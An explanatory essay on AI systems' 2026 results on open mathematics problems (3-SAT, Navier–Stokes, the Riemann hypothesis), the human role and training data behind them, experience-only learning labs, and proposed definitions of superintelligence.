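3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition has three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion when *n* is 50. Some methods are better than trying every combination, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, held that for some constant *c* greater than 1, no method could solve every case in fewer than about *c*ⁿ steps, so the worst cases would always take exponential time.

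*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, the number of variables. If a method takes 1.3ⁿ steps, doubling *n* squares the running time. If it takes 2^√*n* steps, one example of slower growth, *n* has to quadruple before the running time squares. The result concerns only how fast the running time grows, so the algorithm may still be slow on problems of a useful size.

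According to the paper's provenance statement, an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and "no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. A model at OpenAI independently reached a similar result at about the same time, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The website hosting Anthropic's paper labels the text as mainly AI-generated and says people understand "some parts" of it.

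"No human input" presumably doesn't cover the request itself, since somebody had to set the model to work on 3-SAT. The three-sentence provenance statement doesn't describe the prompt or the model's tools, or give the number of other attempts that had failed. The paper cites 92 earlier works, including a survey of the octonions (an eight-dimensional number system) and research from 2024 and 2026 on related conjectures. The model may have used these works to find the algorithm, or the researchers may have added some of them later, while improving the paper. Either way, the result builds on a great deal of human mathematics.

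### Navier–Stokes and 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents, all powered by one internal model, reached this answer around 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it.

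OpenAI's staff made many decisions along the way:

- They chose the problems. On 1 September they heard a rumour that two of the Millennium Prize Problems had fallen, and set their agents to work on all the open ones and a few others.
- They asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others to prove that they can break down.
- About 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
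- They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available.
- They used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that solved the problem received this guidance.

On this account, the staff contributed more management than mathematics, since the ideas they passed around came from the agents. But deciding which problem looks promising is also part of research. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as both autonomous and directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, which seems fair. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of the effort in the "millions of dollars". The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem, more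 than 9,000 times the figure Anthropic gives for finding its 3-SAT algorithm.

The idea of using an outside force in the solution came from human mathematicians. The official statement of the problem allows for one, but most experts left it out because they expected it to make no difference. According to Scientific American, two mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, realised that it might offer a way to break the equations. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, later took up their approach. With help from Anthropic's models, the pair used it to prove on 15 August that the Euler equations break down.

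Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about this progress and adopted the pair's method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this and said the company's model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does follow a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, and it recognises their priority on the forced version of the Euler problem. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it considers this unlikely.

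The dispute is relevant to how independent the agents were. A rumour that someone has solved a problem is useful even without the solution, because it shows where effort is likely to succeed. If a company trains a model on its users' conversations, the model can also learn experts' unpublished ideas without anyone intending to teach it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, gives the best possible estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, on 20 November 2026. The proof also covers a more general version, for functions called Dirichlet *L*-functions.

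The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four checks of it. He compiled every file, listed the axioms behind the main theorems, replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel, and ran a separately written checker on the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on. All four checks finished without errors, and the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

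People will need much longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long and still assumes without proof thirteen statements that the Lean version proves.

Alpöge contributed far more to this proof than anyone reports contributing to the 3-SAT algorithm. By his own account, he had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. He had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a situation where the combination might also work. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested, among other things, the length of a chain of constructions central to the argument. Alpöge says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved, so he probably could not have finished alone.

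It is also unclear whether Claude could have started alone. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt that offers a partial comparison. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. During this time, Sumner mostly sent variants of "keep going".

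That attempt produced a new lower bound related to the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, but not a proof. The later attempt might have gone further because of Alpöge's guidance, a better model, or more computing time, and nobody has reported an experiment that separates these explanations. The proof is therefore evidence of what Claude and a strong mathematician can do together, but it doesn't show that Claude is better at such problems than the mathematician.

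### Open problems compared with benchmarks

A model's lead on a benchmark depends on which people took the test, how hard they tried and whether the answer key is right. Solving a famous open problem avoids most of these weaknesses. The comparison group includes the best specialists, who had years to work on the problem and could use libraries and computers and ask colleagues. They had good reasons to try, including a $1 million prize for each Millennium problem. There was no answer key to leak into the training data. And since Lean checks the proof, a model gets no credit for agreeing with experts' mistakes.

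An open problem is still a better test of ability if people had been looking for the solution in the right direction. Researchers had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and its stronger version to argue that many other problems are hard. For example, one paper Anthropic cites shows that a standard way of comparing two strings of text can't be made much faster unless the stronger version is false. Researchers who expect a hypothesis to be true may spend less effort looking for an algorithm that would refute it. The experts who ignored the outside force in Navier–Stokes likewise passed over the approach that worked. Finding an approach that experts overlooked is a real achievement, but a different one from getting further than they could with an approach they had all tried.

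A published proof doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, as a benchmark score would. A model that solved one famous problem and failed on 99 others would still have done something that no person had done. OpenAI's agents attempted every open Millennium problem, but the company reports a solution to only one, and its staff took agents off the others before the effort ended. These results show that models can solve some problems that no expert had been able to solve, but not how often they can do this or whether a model would beat mathematicians on a random selection of open problems.

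These results also cover only one kind of task. Each problem was stated exactly and a computer could check whether a solution was correct, so thousands of agents could make millions of mistakes as long as one eventually found a proof. This approach wouldn't work for a doctor, who can't treat the same patient 10,000 times and keep the best result, or for a lawyer drafting a contract, who has no program that can pick out the best draft.

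### Working alone and learning alone

The model that found the 3-SAT algorithm worked without human input, but Anthropic may still have used human supervision to train it. The reverse is also possible, since a developer could train a model entirely with a proof checker and then have a mathematician guide it through every step of a proof.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose very little about how they trained the models behind the 2026 results. Anthropic identifies its model only as "an internal Claude research model" in the provenance statement of its 3-SAT paper. OpenAI says it began training its model on 28 August, that training was continuing when it published the proof, and that de-identified user data may have contributed. It doesn't say which rewards the model received, or whether people wrote demonstrations, supplied answers or compared responses. The accounts of the Riemann proof cover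 the mathematics but not Claude's training.

These models probably learned with some human supervision. Anthropic used human labels to train at least one earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. But a model can learn to be polite from people's preferences and learn to prove theorems from a proof checker. If these models were trained in a similar way, they may have learned to solve these problems with little human supervision, even though their training as a whole included plenty.

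Developers could test this by taking a pretrained model, training it only with rewards from proof checkers and programs, and seeing whether it solves problems of similar difficulty. A full list of the human demonstrations, answers and preferences used in a model's training would also help. Until such evidence is available, the 2026 results support the claim of superhuman performance in mathematics but leave open whether a model reached it without human supervision.

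### Two companies that want to start from experience

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning without human data. It raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, according to Kahn. In June 2026 the company chose Google Cloud to provide its computing power, using NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes the company as an "anti-LLM" (large language model) developer that wants to build "superlearners".

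Three of the six "cofounders" who joined by September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. Ineffable's plan is more ambitious because it skips imitation and aims at much more than a game. The company appears not to have published any results yet, so the case for its plan is based mostly on what Silver and his colleagues achieved at DeepMind.

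Oak Lab, which Richard Sutton founded with his former student Khurram Javed, wants to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. Developers usually train a model, release it and leave its parameters fixed until the next round of training. Sutton and Javed object because of what they call the big world hypothesis. They think the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge of it will always be approximate and need constant updating.

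Constant updating can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton says this is "totally curable" with the ideas behind the pair's continual backprop algorithm, according to Sequoia Capital, which interviewed them. The algorithm regularly resets a few little-used units so that the network can keep learning. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, but it doesn't seem to have published evidence that it can do so.

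The two companies' systems will be hard to compare with current models. Sutton thinks large language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence. An agent that learned a new job over several months might therefore impress him more than another proof, though it might be useless for proving theorems.

### Is there any merit in removing human text?

Human text may still be a good starting point for a model, even if human answers sometimes hold it back. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss a relevant argument by N. Lawrence in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. People can think much faster than they can speak or write, so they have to compress what they know into general concepts to share it. A computer can send and receive data so quickly that it may not need such concepts and may never develop them. If Lawrence is right, human text could give a model useful ideas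 that it would not form from raw experience. Genewein and colleagues say that training on human data does seem to produce models that can reason with human abstractions, but they are unsure whether this fully solves the problem.

The mathematical results of 2026 also suggest that human text is valuable. The Riemann proof derives from an older argument by the mathematician Stepanov, and the Navier–Stokes agents could consult a stored copy of the internet. A system that started with only Lean's axioms could prove true statements forever without coming across the zeta function. The rules of logic determine which proofs are valid, but they don't define a goal the way the rules of Go define winning, and people have mostly decided which theorems are worth proving.

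Human text can also pass on experts' assumptions, as Silver and Sutton warn, such as the belief that an outside force makes no difference to the Navier–Stokes equations. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had read the same literature and still questioned that belief, so learning from a field doesn't require accepting all its assumptions. In Go, self-play without human games worked better than training that used them, at least in DeepMind's experiments. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on two language models of equal size that differ only in whether they started with human text.

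Avoiding human answers makes practical sense when people are often wrong or can't judge the work. The case for also removing human text is much weaker so far. It would be stronger if a system without that text learned faster or solved problems that other systems couldn't. Otherwise, a developer would be giving up centuries of accumulated knowledge just to make a purer claim that the system learned without human supervision.

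### Thresholds beyond the individual expert

*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for Google DeepMind, describes four possible routes from human-level AI to artificial superintelligence (ASI): larger models with more data, new technical approaches, better coordination between agents, and AI systems that improve themselves. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, defines superintelligence by a standard far higher than beating the best person at one task.

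An ASI would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so at least ten times faster. If there were 20,000 experts, the system would need to do better in a year than they did in 200,000 person-years. The experts may use only the technology and knowledge available in 2010, because otherwise they could build an ASI to solve the problem for them. The system must pass this test on virtually every kind of task people care about, which rules out specialised programs like AlphaGo.

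Even on Navier–Stokes alone, it is hard to say whether OpenAI's agents met the goal. They took less than four days to solve a problem that had been open for about 90 years, but tens of thousands of experts had never worked on it together. The agents could also use everything people had discovered since 2010, which the imaginary experts could not.

Genewein and colleagues base their idea of general intelligence on a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the report's authors. It can be written as

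*Υ*(*π*) = Σ_*μ* 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent, *μ* is a task, and *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected score on that task. *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. The sum covers every task that a computer could in principle simulate. Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as a guide to what "general" means. By this measure, solving a few mathematics problems would add very little to a system's score.

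Genewein and colleagues also consider defining an ASI as a system that performs as well alone as with a large group of people helping. The Riemann proof would probably fall short of this standard, because Alpöge's ideas seem to have made a difference. The researchers decide against the definition, partly because people would still need to direct even a very powerful system towards results they find worthwhile.

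Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject the emphasis on generality and question whether humans themselves are general. They propose aiming for a system that can learn to exceed people at any important human task and can also do useful things that people can't. The 2026 proofs fit the last part of this description. To test the rest, researchers would have to give a system many important tasks it had never practised and measure how quickly it overtook the specialists in each.

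Neither threshold requires a system to learn without human supervision. But Genewein and colleagues expect learning from experience to become more important, because a model that generates its own data by acting in simulations and the real world could keep improving after good human text runs out.
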